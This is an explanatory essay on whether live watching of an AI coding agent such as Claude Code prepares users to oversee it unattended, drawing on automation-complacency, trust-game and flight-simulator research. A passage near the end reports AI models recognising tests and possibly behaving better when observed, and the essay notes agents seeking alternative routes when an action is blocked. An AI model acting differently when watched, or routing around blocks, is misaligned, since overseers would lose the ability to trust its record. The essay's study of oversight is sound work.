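# Does watching an AI agent work teach people to oversee it when they are not watching?

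## What watching an agent could teach, and how to tell whether it did

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A hypothetical programmer at an online shop starts using one, Anthropic's Claude Code, for small repairs to the software that handles orders. For three weeks she gives it four tasks a day, reads the commands in every run as they appear, and steps in when something looks wrong. As far as she can tell, all sixty runs end in working code. Over the next four weeks she gives it ten tasks a day, two hundred in total, and does other work while it runs, looking only at the results.

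Whether the three weeks taught her anything she can use in the next four depends partly on what changed when she stopped watching. At first she was doing live watching, which means following an agent's actions as they happen, with the chance to stop or correct it. Afterwards she relied on background execution, in which the agent works while its user does something else and sees only messages, a record or the finished result. Anthropic describes this as handing off independent tasks and checking back later. Its interface lists the sessions by state and shows how many agents are waiting for an answer.

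Permission is separate from watching, though the two usually change together. An approval prompt is a request that the user allow one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Automatic approval lets the agent act without asking the user, with or without an automated check. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. A user can still read every line in auto mode, or approve prompts in Manual mode without reading them.

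Where auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command in Manual mode includes an answer that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. Many newer users don't make that choice because their sessions already start in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, except for people who had set another default. These newer users would have to choose to spend time watching the agent, so it matters whether they gain anything from it.

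Anthropic aims its automated check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The check is not aimed at ordinary coding mistakes, such as applying a discount twice to every order over fifty dollars. If the shop's tests don't cover that case, the result is a silent defect, a fault in finished work that triggers no error message and passes the visible checks. When the agent runs in the background, the programmer has to find the defect afterward.

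### Trust, and the supervisor who loses practice

Researchers studied this problem in automation long before language models. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. The programmer may trust the agent with a one-line fix and still type it herself because explaining it would take longer. In their account, trust takes the place of supervision once direct observation becomes impractical, as it does for her from the fourth week on.

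Calibrated trust means reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See add two distinctions. Resolution is how well a person's trust separates good performance from bad. Someone who trusts an agent that fails one run in five about as much as one that fails one in a hundred has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A programmer with specific trust relies on the agent more for page layouts than for database queries if it is better at layouts, and reconsiders that trust when an update changes the underlying model.

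To oversee an agent without watching it, a person needs a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, how it does it and where it fails. Finished work mostly shows what the agent did, while watching it live also shows how. An observer might see that it reads the tests before the code, or that it guesses the name of a database field when it can't find one. Lee and See call these two kinds of information performance and process, and they argue that people can draw inferences from one to the other. This is the best reason to expect watching to teach something that good results alone would not.

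The lesson may also wear off. Lee and See describe a loop in which people check a machine less often once they trust it, so they miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. Monitoring decay is the decline of checking or detection over time or with repeated success, and experimenters have studied it in flight simulators for decades. Complacency is a narrower term that implies criticism. It means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and running an agent in the background is meant to let the user attend to other tasks.

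Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a different loss, that of the skills and knowledge people gain by doing the work themselves. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators who used to control the process by hand now monitored the machine that controlled it and took over when it failed. Physical skills fade without use. Knowledge that is rarely used also becomes harder to recall, and people learn how to handle a plant only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

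The analogy between the programmer and the plant operator is close but imperfect. The programmer still writes code, so her general skill may hold up. But she stops practising how to read this agent's behaviour, and in that respect she resembles the operator.

Bainbridge also described a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, which is knowing what the process is doing now. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to acquire it. A user who runs an agent in the background lacks this knowledge and sometimes needs it at short notice. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. The programmer must then judge a single command without having seen the two hours of work that led up to it. If she allows a harmful command because the agent proposed it, she makes a commission error, which means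 following a wrong automated recommendation.

### Three things that might carry over

By watching the agent, the programmer could form an estimate of how often it fails, learn where it fails, and develop a habit of checking its work. These need separate measurements, because a person can have any one without the others.

To test the estimate, a researcher would ask her, before the unattended runs begin, how many of the next hundred she expects to fail. Someone else would then have to grade those runs, because her own tally would leave out every silent defect she missed. Even a good guess wouldn't prove that *watching* taught her the rate, because she could have got it from the sixty results or from a published benchmark. The researcher would need to compare the guesses of people who watched with those of a second group who saw the same sixty results but none of the steps. The researcher should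 also record what she actually hands over to the agent, because trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and people do not always act on the numbers they give.

One way to test whether an overseer knows where the agent fails is to show her forty new tasks and ask which ones it will get wrong. Knowing the overall failure rate won't help her choose, because someone who gives every task a 5% chance of failure can be right on average and still be unable to identify a single bad run. Knowing where the agent fails is useful when she has time to review only some of its work. If ten of two hundred runs are failures and she can review twenty, she will find one failure on average by picking at random, but could find all ten by picking well.

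To measure her habit of checking, a researcher can record how many finished runs she opens after the switch, how long she spends on each, whether she reruns the tests, and whether she looks at the execution trace, the stored record of the steps the agent took. The researcher has to keep recording for weeks, or they will miss a slow decline. They also have to plant some faults, because a person can carry out the checks without paying attention. Bainbridge noted that plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Anthropic similarly thinks that people can come to answer approval prompts out of habit.

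A drop in checking may be quite reasonable, however. Lee and See report an argument of the psychologist Neville Moray that the best amount of monitoring balances its cost against the probability of failure. In the simplest version, a review is worth doing when

chance of failure × chance that the review finds it × cost of the fault > cost of the review.

Suppose the agent fails in 5% of runs and a missed fault takes five hours to repair. A review that catches every fault saves fifteen minutes per run on average, so it is worth spending ten minutes on. If the same review catches only half the faults, it saves seven and a half minutes and isn't worth ten. The programmer would then do better to change how she reviews than to review more. Judging whether she is complacent therefore requires knowing the failure rate, the stakes and her skill at finding faults, as well as how many files she opens.

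She might also carry over the wrong habit. Live watching trains her to judge the next action, such as whether a command should run or whether this is the right file. But finished work can be wrong because the agent left something out, such as a refund case it didn't handle, and no action on the screen would have drawn her attention to the omission.

### What sixty good runs allow

Suppose first that the programmer never had to step in, and that all sixty results really were correct. The agent might still fail on later runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. For sixty runs, that limit is 3/60, or 5%.

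The rule follows from the chance of sixty clean runs, which is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ if the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 4.9%. An agent that fails more often than that would produce sixty clean runs less than one time in twenty.

At a failure rate of 5%, two hundred unattended runs would contain ten failures on average. Ten is the upper limit given her evidence, and the true rate could be far lower. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it feels. An agent that fails in 2% of runs has about a 30% chance of getting through sixty without a failure, and would then fail about four times in the next two hundred. To bring the upper limit down to one expected failure in two hundred runs, the programmer would need to watch six hundred clean runs, which would take thirty weeks at four runs a day,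 five days a week.

Now suppose that she stepped in three times, each time saving a run that would have failed. Her results would still be sixty out of sixty, but the agent alone would have failed in three of those runs, or 5%. The best estimate for two hundred runs without her is now ten failures, which was previously the upper limit. The new upper limit is about 12%, or some 25 failures in two hundred runs.

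Finally, suppose she noticed only half the failures. Then there were six. She corrected three and missed the other three, which went into the shop's software. The results still look perfect to her, but without her corrections the agent fails 10% of the time, so she should expect about twenty failures in her two hundred unattended runs. In general, if she corrected *c* runs out of *n* and noticed a share *d* of all failures, the agent alone fails at a rate of about *c*/(*n* × *d*).

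She can't work out *d* from what she saw in the three weeks, because she has no memory of the failures she missed. She could estimate it by going back over the sixty finished runs with a slower and different kind of check, or by asking a colleague to plant faults and counting how many she finds. *c* is somewhat uncertain too, but with the opposite effect. An agent that opens the wrong file may correct itself two steps later, so some of the runs she corrected may have succeeded without her.

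### How watched runs mislead

Her own corrections, then, can make the agent look better than it is. When she stops watching, the agent loses the help she gave during runs, but it still benefits if she learned to word her requests more exactly or wrote it a standing instruction about field names.

The tasks people watch may also differ from the ones they don't. People tend to begin with small jobs they understand and to keep the long ones for the background, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours. Longer tasks can fail more often simply because they are longer. If we crudely assume that an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong in each half hour of work, a half-hour task fails 2% of the time and a four-hour task about 15% of the time. The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Lee and See point out that automation may perform well in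 some circumstances and badly in others, so appropriate trust depends on how well people can tell the circumstances apart. A mental model of the agent is more useful for this than a failure rate. A programmer who knows that the agent guesses at field names can expect trouble with an unfamiliar database, even if she never watched it work on one, but if she knew only that it fails 5% of the time, she would have no way to adjust that figure for the new task.

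Lastly, the agent may act differently when nobody is watching, and Claude Code's documentation describes some of the differences. Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although it will still ask when the user's instructions explicitly rely on its doing so. In Manual mode the agent might have asked the programmer which of two customer tables she meant, and she would have told it. In auto mode it may pick one itself, and she has never seen how well it chooses. The automated check can also change the course of a run, because the agent usually looks for another way to reach the goal when an action is blocked. She never saw it do this in three weeks of Manual mode.

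A model might also infer from the replies it receives, or from their absence, whether a person is there, and act differently even when the setting stays the same. She can't learn from her sixty runs whether that happens, because she watched all of them. To find out, she would have to give the agent the same tasks with and without a watcher, in the same mode and with no corrections, and have someone grade the results without knowing which runs were watched.

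## A trust game with watched and unwatched rounds

Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) made a similar comparison with a person in the agent's place. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, they paired strangers to play the same game repeatedly for money, and let one player see what the other did in only some rounds. The task never changed and the watching player could not step in, which removes two of the three reasons why watched runs can mislead. The remaining reason is that the watched player may act differently when nobody is looking.

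Schweitzer and his co-authors separate compliance from trustworthiness. Compliance means doing what someone wants when they can see it and respond, for instance with punishment. Trustworthiness means doing what they want when they can't see it and there will be no repercussions. In these terms, users see an agent's compliance while they watch it work and rely on its trustworthiness when they leave it running unwatched.

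### How the game worked

The experiments adapt the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player, the trustor, starts with some money and can keep it or pass some to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the trustor passes, and the trustee decides how much of the larger sum to send back. In Study 1 the trustor began each round with five points, each worth ten cents, and the multiplier was four. A trustor who passed two points gave the trustee eight. If the trustee sent back four, the trustor finished the round with seven points and the trustee with four. The trustor profited from passing points whenever the trustee sent back more than a quarter of the larger sum.

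Eighty pairs completed Study 1. Each pair played at least ten rounds together, and every round after that had an 85% chance of being followed by another, so nobody knew which would be the last. The software randomly decided whether the trustor would see each round, with a 40% chance for some pairs and an 80% chance for others. Trustors learned what the trustee had returned in unwatched rounds only after the whole experiment ended. Because trustors never chose when to look, the game shows what they come to believe but not whether they keep up a habit of checking.

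Some trustees also had notice, meaning that before deciding, they knew whether the trustor would see that round. The trustor knew whether the trustee had notice, and always knew beforehand whether a round would be watched. A suspicious trustor could therefore pass points in the watched rounds and keep all five in the unwatched ones.

### What trustees did out of sight

Trustees cooperated if they returned more than the trustor had passed. Those with notice cooperated in 88% of watched rounds and 35% of unwatched ones. Thirty of the 42 cooperated more often when the trustor could see, and only six cooperated every time. Trustees without notice couldn't tell the rounds apart, so their partners saw a fair sample of their behavior. Notice mostly changed which rounds trustees cooperated in, and the overall rate of cooperation did not differ reliably between pairs with and without it. *Trust but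 Verify* (Schweitzer and Ho, 2005) reported the same split between watched and unwatched rounds in an earlier experiment with 210 participants, according to a summary in Decision Science News.

Trustors adjusted far less. In the pairs with notice, they passed something in 94% of watched rounds and 83% of unwatched ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and 29 of 42 trustors passed something in every round. When the chance of monitoring was 40%, trustors earned a return of about 85% on the points they passed in watched rounds and lost 24% in unwatched ones. When it was 80%, they earned 81% and lost 8%. The 95% confidence intervals for the unwatched returns run from −60% to 12% at the 40% chance and from −45% to 39% at the 80% chance. Study 1 therefore shows no reliable gain from passing points in unwatched rounds, but it doesn't establish that trustors lost money by doing so.

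Trustors may also have had a good reason to pass money in the unwatched rounds. Trustees always learned how much the trustor had passed, so a trustor who held back in those rounds might have seemed distrustful and damaged cooperation in the profitable watched rounds. A shrewd trustor could expect the trustee to keep the money and still pass it to maintain goodwill.

### Misjudgment or goodwill

Schweitzer and colleagues paid some trustors to predict their partners' choices in order to separate these explanations. The 42 pairs in Study 2, in Singapore, played a simpler version in which every trustee had notice and the chance of monitoring was always 40%. The trustor either kept six Singapore dollars or passed all six, which became eighteen. The trustee then either returned nine dollars or kept all eighteen, so passing was profitable on average only if the trustee shared more than two-thirds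 of the time. In 24 pairs, the trustor began each round by saying what they would do in the trustee's place and guessing what the trustee would do, and earned fifty cents for each correct guess.

These trustors guessed wrong in 17% of watched rounds and 45% of unwatched ones. In 83% of the unwatched errors, the trustor expected the trustee to share but the trustee kept the money. Trustees shared in only 23% of unwatched rounds, so always guessing "keep" would have been right about 77% of the time, compared with the trustors' 55%. Trustors knew before every guess whether the trustee expected to be seen, but they made poor use of this information, which was their best clue to when the trustee would keep the money.

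The error rates imply that trustors predicted sharing in a little over half of the unwatched rounds, more than twice the true rate. They passed the money in 54% of those rounds and lost more than three dollars per pass on average. Some predicted "keep" and passed anyway, as a trustor would if they were passing only to gain goodwill. The correlation of 0.61 between guesses and passes implies that about one pass in five went with a guess of "keep" and the rest with "share". The wish for goodwill may also have influenced the passes that went with "share", because a trustor who thought sharing was 55% likely would guess "share" even though passing was profitable only above 67%. But that wish doesn't explain why the guesses were so often wrong in the same direction.

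Having to predict the trustee didn't make trustors more careful. Those who made no predictions passed in 57% of unwatched rounds, almost the same share as those who did. Information about other pairs didn't make trustors more careful either. Twenty-five trustors in Study 3 saw a table after every round of what other pairs in the same session had done, in both watched and unwatched rounds. They passed in 49% of their own unwatched rounds, compared with 47% for trustors without the table. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people give their own experience more weight than other people's, even when their own comes from a biased sample. After sixty clean runs, the programmer might discount a published failure rate for the same reason.

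Across the three studies, trustees with notice cooperated 51 to 63 percentage points less often when the trustor couldn't see them, while trustors passed money only 11 to 28 points less often:

| Pairs with notice | Trustees cooperated: watched | Trustees cooperated: unwatched | Trustors passed: watched | Trustors passed: unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 88% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Study 2, no predictions | 82% | 23% | 75% | 57% |
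| Study 2, with predictions | 86% | 23% | 77% | 54% |
| Study 3, own game only | 85% | 34% | 68% | 47% |
| Study 3, saw other pairs | 85% | 26% | 77% | 49% |

### How much each good round added

Schweitzer and colleagues also examined how trust changed as a game went on. For each unwatched round they counted how many times the trustor had so far passed money in a watched round and seen the trustee cooperate (*C*), and how many times the trustee had failed to (*N*). They then fitted a linear regression to the trustors' decisions. In Study 2 the result was

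chance of passing in an unwatched round = 0.478 + 0.043 × *C* − 0.167 × *N*.

A trustor who had seen five good rounds and no bad ones would thus pass about 69% of the time, and a single bad round would lower that to 53%. Each good round also made the trustor 6.1 percentage points more likely to predict that the trustee would share unseen. The effects on passing were similar in Study 3, where a good round raised the chance by 3.9 percentage points and a bad one lowered it by 15.1. In Study 1, a good round raised it by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance, although the number of points that trustors passed rose more clearly.

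The regression alone doesn't prove that the good rounds caused the trust. *C* can rise only when the trustor passes money, so trusting people collect more good rounds, and they would probably pass more in unwatched rounds anyway. Study 4 avoids this problem because everyone in it considered the same history. Schweitzer and colleagues asked students to imagine playing as the trustor, and analysed the answers of the 117 who fully understood the rules. At first, the students expected 41% of trustees to share in an unwatched round, which was already too optimistic. After imagining one, two and three good watched rounds, they put the chance that their partner would share in an unwatched round at 39%, 45% and 49%. The shifts are small and the game was imagined, but the results are broadly consistent with the regression.

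Some increase in trust can be reasonable. Suppose one trustee in five shares even when unwatched and the other four never do. If those four always share when watched, ten good watched rounds are no evidence of trustworthiness, and the chance that the partner is trustworthy stays at 20%. If they instead fail to share in one watched round in ten, ten good rounds raise that chance to about 42%. How much the trustor can learn from watching therefore depends on how often untrustworthy partners fail to share while watched.

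### When the surveillance gets the credit

Earlier experiments had found that watching someone behave well can leave the watcher less trusting. In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had people supervise two subordinates, one of whom they were randomly assigned to watch more closely. As the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer recounts, when the supervisors could choose whom to watch more closely on a second task, they picked the same person again. Both subordinates had produced similar work, so the supervisors' only reason for suspicion was that they had watched that person more closely before. Arie Kruglanski reported the same tendency in 1970.

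*Normal Acts of Irrational Trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) draws on a principle from the psychologist Harold Kelley that accounts for such results. People attribute an effect less to one cause when they can see another plausible cause. If a subordinate might have worked hard only because the boss was watching, the hard work is weak evidence of good character.

A binding contract can have the same effect. In an experiment that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002, the trustor could keep eight dollars or pass them to the trustee, which tripled them to twenty-four. The trustee could then split the money evenly or keep twenty dollars and return four. According to *Doing Away with Lawyers* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, some trustors heard that the trustee had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the trustee had rejected it. All of them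 passed the money under the contract, but only about 40% did afterwards. Among trustors who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round.

These results conflict with the 2018 experiments less than they seem to. In Studies 2 and 3, trustors also passed less when they couldn't see the trustee, though they greatly underestimated how much being watched changed the trustee's behavior. That still doesn't explain why trust fell so much further when the contract was removed, or why Strickland's supervisors trusted a person less because they had watched that person.

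Schweitzer and colleagues point to how obvious the outside cause of cooperation was. In Malhotra and Murnighan's study, everyone knew that a contract forced the trustee to cooperate. In the later game, a watched trustee could still keep the money, and a few did, so sharing looked like a free choice. The studies also differed in how the safeguard was removed, which Schweitzer and colleagues don't discuss. Malhotra and Murnighan's trustors heard that the trustee had personally turned the contract down, which is itself a reason for suspicion, whereas in the later game a random draw decided which rounds were unwatched.

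In Strickland's experiment, supervisors could see that the less-watched subordinate had done just as well, and could conclude that this person didn't need watching. The trustors in the 2018 study, by contrast, had no results from unwatched rounds until the game was over, so they inferred them from what they had seen in the watched rounds.

Accounting researchers have found the same rise in trust in a different setting. Coletti, Sedatole and Towry (2005), in *The effect of control systems on trust and cooperation in collaborative environments*, studied formal controls, such as monitoring and sanctions, that reduce people's incentive to exploit their partners. The controls increased trust between the people working under them, and the trust lasted after the controls were removed. Douthit, Garrett and Way (2020), in *New Controls and the Development of Trust*, offer another explanation. People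 tend to start out trusting strangers, so the difference in trust between the groups might have arisen because the comparison group, which had no controls, saw bad behaviour and lost trust.

To test this, Douthit and colleagues gave some participants experience without the control before introducing it. They then measured trust by how much money participants sent their coworker in an investment game. The control still increased trust among people who had previously met only the task or only the coworker, which counts against the rival explanation. It increased trust less among people who had already seen the same coworker do the same task without the control. Someone who first watches an agent and later lets it run alone has these experiences in the opposite order. When she decides how much to hand over, she lacks the earlier experience of unwatched work that limited the increase in trust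 in the study.

### An agent has no wages to protect

Trustees kept the money in unwatched rounds because they profited from it. The shop's coding agent gains nothing by applying a discount twice, and it would probably make that mistake whether or not the programmer was watching. The trust game also measures goodwill, since sharing eighteen dollars takes no skill, while most of the programmer's worries are about the agent's ability. Watching therefore tells her more about ordinary mistakes than it tells the trustor about unwatched rounds, provided that she recognises the mistakes and the watched tasks resemble the later ones.

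The trustees' half of the result would carry over to an AI agent only if the agent could tell when someone was watching and tended to act differently then. Models sometimes recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were in a test. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test, and the number of attacks alone doesn't show which. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. But a model that can recognise a test may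 not notice whether a user is at the screen during an ordinary job, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

The trustors' mistake depends less on the partner's motives. They treated behaviour under one set of conditions as evidence about behaviour under another. The programmer can do the same with an agent that has no motives, because her corrections and the easier tasks make watched runs look better anyway. It is uncertain whether people make this mistake as readily with software, because the partners in all these experiments were human. A user who thinks of the agent as a tool may not judge its character, and may credit the approval prompts for its clean record, as Malhotra and Murnighan's trustors apparently credited the contract. But Weber and colleagues argue that people who depend on someone are inclined to see that person as trustworthy, look for less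 information and read ambiguous signs favourably. They were writing about human relationships, but the programmer depends on her agent in a similar way once she has planned her day around not watching it.

Unlike the trustors, who had no information about unwatched rounds, she sees the results of her unwatched runs. But some of those results may have defects that don't show, and these may falsely reassure her. In the first week, she could let the agent do a few typical tasks alone and have a colleague check the results thoroughly. That would give her the kind of experience that made Douthit and colleagues' participants harder to mislead. Later she could pick finished runs at random for the same check, without telling the agent beforehand which ones. She would then be judging the agent on a fair sample of its work, like the trustors whose partners weren't told in advance when they would be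 watched.

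## Flight simulator operators who stopped noticing failures

Unlike the trustors in those games, who couldn't look at unwatched rounds, someone who leaves an agent running can usually check on it. Whether they do depends partly on what else they are busy with. Psychologists recreated that situation in flight simulators in the early 1990s. The automation worked the same way whether or not anyone was looking at it, so the experiments show what happens to the person watching.

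### Three jobs on one screen

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The 24 participants in the main experiment weren't pilots. Each had a computer screen showing three tasks at once. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and in another they pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. A third window showed four engine gauges, which software monitored. When a pointer moved out of range, the software normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds.

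Sometimes the software missed a fault. When it did, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only the displaced pointer showed that something was wrong. The participant had ten seconds to press the right key, after which the pointer returned to normal whether or not they had pressed it. To a participant who missed all of these failures, the system would have seemed to work perfectly, much as the agent does to the programmer when she misses silent defects.

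Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) described the experiment's design in an earlier account, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Participants worked for four half-hour sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks with sixteen faults per block. In the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

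Before any of this, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and both groups detected faults at similarly high rates. The experimenters then told participants to concentrate on the target and the fuel because software would take over the gauges. They also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

### What two hours of steady automation did

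The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. The variable group caught more of the software's failures in every later block, and after the fourth block it was catching over 80% of them, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that detection became substantially worse after about 20 minutes under automation.

The number of failures does not explain why the variable group did better. Over the first ten blocks, the software left 45 failures to each person in the variable group, 20 to each person in the constant high reliability group and 70 to each person in the constant low reliability group. People with 70 failures did no better than people with 20, and both groups did worse than people with 45. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising.

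They had predicted the main result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an attitude to a device on first meeting it, and the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Sixty clean runs in a row would favor such a commitment. Automation whose performance visibly varies should keep the attitude from hardening.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off without restoring the participants' old instructions, so the participants had to catch all 32 remaining faults themselves. The constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level. A programmer might face something similar if an update suddenly made her agent much worse at a job it used to do well.

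Automation with constant reliability made operators worse at detecting failures only when they had other tasks to do. In the second experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and varying the software's reliability made no difference. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people who monitored for conflicts between aircraft with a computer's help also showed no loss of detection.

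### When failures are rare

Software that misses one fault in eight is unreliable by aviation standards, and an operator of the "high" reliability version met a failure every five minutes on average. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore studied automation that failed only once. Participants caught the failure more often when it came in the first ten minutes of a session than in the last ten. Because there was only one failure, seeing the automation fail and recover many times can't explain the decline.

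*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which also declined as participants gained experience with the system. Participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well as its reliability increased.

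The kind of display also mattered a great deal. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bailey (2004) reports that people did worst on displays that took more thought to read, and kept getting worse on them with experience. A refund case missing from four hundred lines of new code is much harder to recognise than a pointer outside its range, so the programmer should not expect to match the people who watched only gauges, even when she gives a review her full attention.

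### The experiment again, with an eye tracker

Other researchers repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 new participants, recorded where they looked, and asked after each session how much they trusted the automation. People whose automation stayed highly reliable throughout again detected the fewest failures. They did worse than the variable-reliability group even in the blocks where that group's automation was equally reliable, so a low failure rate alone did not explain the difference.

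Unlike in the original study, people whose automation was constantly poor did about as well as the variable group. The researchers suspected that a difference in procedure was responsible, because they could not obtain every detail of the original. Chance could also have played a part, since each condition had six people. The claim that steadiness dulls attention is therefore much better supported for good automation than for bad, and users are likely to leave good automation running.

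The eye movements only partly support the word "complacency". People with the steady, reliable software left longer gaps between looks at the gauges. The gaps grew over the first three blocks, consistent with growing confidence, but from the fourth block they shrank towards those of the other groups. These participants did not report trusting the automation more than others did, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring. They knew the software was imperfect and saw few failures, so they may have suspected that they were missing some.

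Even so, operators who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often (a correlation of 0.34 between trust and the gap between looks) and caught fewer failures (−0.39). The gap between looks correlated more strongly with detection than trust did, at −0.57. Recording when a user looks at an agent's work may therefore be a better way to learn whether she is still supervising it than asking how much she trusts it.

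### Attention as the explanation

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes the lapses to tasks competing for attention. An operator can put off checking the automated task because it normally runs without help, but has to keep correcting the joystick or the target drifts. This explains why the same gauges were easy to monitor alone and hard to monitor alongside other work, a difference that would be hard to explain by attitudes alone.

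Real flights show a similar pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to the US aviation safety system between 1986 and 1992. People lost track of their situation mainly by failing to monitor it, most often because another task distracted them. Gawron's example is an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. Its crew had become absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light while the aircraft lost height.

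People can look in the right place and still miss a failure. Researchers in the same group had wondered whether people missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) report in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* that the gauges' position made no difference in a 1994 experiment, and they conclude that people missed the failures because of a lapse in attention, not because of where they were looking. Someone watching an agent can likewise glance at its window, see text scrolling past as usual, and not take in what command it is running.

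Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Pilots in the simulator missed automation failures much as other people did. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

Singh and colleagues review several attempts to reduce complacency through training, some of them their own. Doubling the time people spent working the gauges by hand beforehand, from 30 minutes to 60, did not reduce complacency. More practice with the automation itself, which was the closest any of these experiments came to a longer period of watching, did not improve detection either. Feedback on performance had no effect on detection. In the first of these experiments, detection kept falling over sessions and blocks, however long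 people had trained. None of this training was designed to teach people how the automation fails. Researchers have tried that with a simulated spacecraft.

A short return to manual control did help. In a 1993 experiment by Mustapha Mouloua and colleagues, also covered in that review, participants worked with automation that was consistently 87.5% reliable. After 40 minutes, some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes and handled the faults by hand. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than before. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simple learning network that reproduces this effect, the basic decline and the benefit of variable reliability, which suggests that operators need not be smug or careless to show the same pattern.

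### How often should one look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to describing these results as complacency. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Even a person who looks exactly as often as they should will miss some signals, so a missed signal does not prove that someone looked too rarely.

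In the simulator, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only half the faults, even if they recognised every one they saw. To catch them all, they would have to look at least every ten seconds, and each look takes their eyes off the joystick task. If the extra looks harm their performance on that task more than the extra detections are worth, a 50% detection rate is the right one. Researchers therefore need to know how often operators should look before they can call anyone complacent.

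The best rate can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose the programmer's agent works for hours at a time and goes off course once in every ten hours of running, on average. Each minute it continues off course adds a minute of repair work, and each look costs her two minutes. If she looks every *T* minutes, an agent that has gone off course will continue for about *T*/2 minutes before she notices. The cost per minute of running is then

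2/*T* + (*T*/2)/600,

where 600 is the number of minutes between failures. The first term falls as she looks less often and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when

*T* = √(2 × 2 × 600) ≈ 49 minutes.

Looking every 49 minutes takes her about five minutes per hour that the agent runs, counting both looks and repairs. Looking every ten minutes would take more than twelve. If the agent improved and went off course only once in forty hours, the best interval would double to 98 minutes. It is sensible for her to look half as often at an agent that has become four times as reliable, but an outsider who counted only her looks might call it monitoring decay.

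But this calculation assumes that she recognises the trouble whenever she looks and that damage builds up gradually. If the agent deletes a database in one command, looking every 49 minutes won't help, so she needs something that stops the command before it runs. She also has to know the failure rate to choose the interval, and she learns it partly by looking. If she lengthens the interval each time she finds no problem, she will be slow to learn that an update has made the agent worse.

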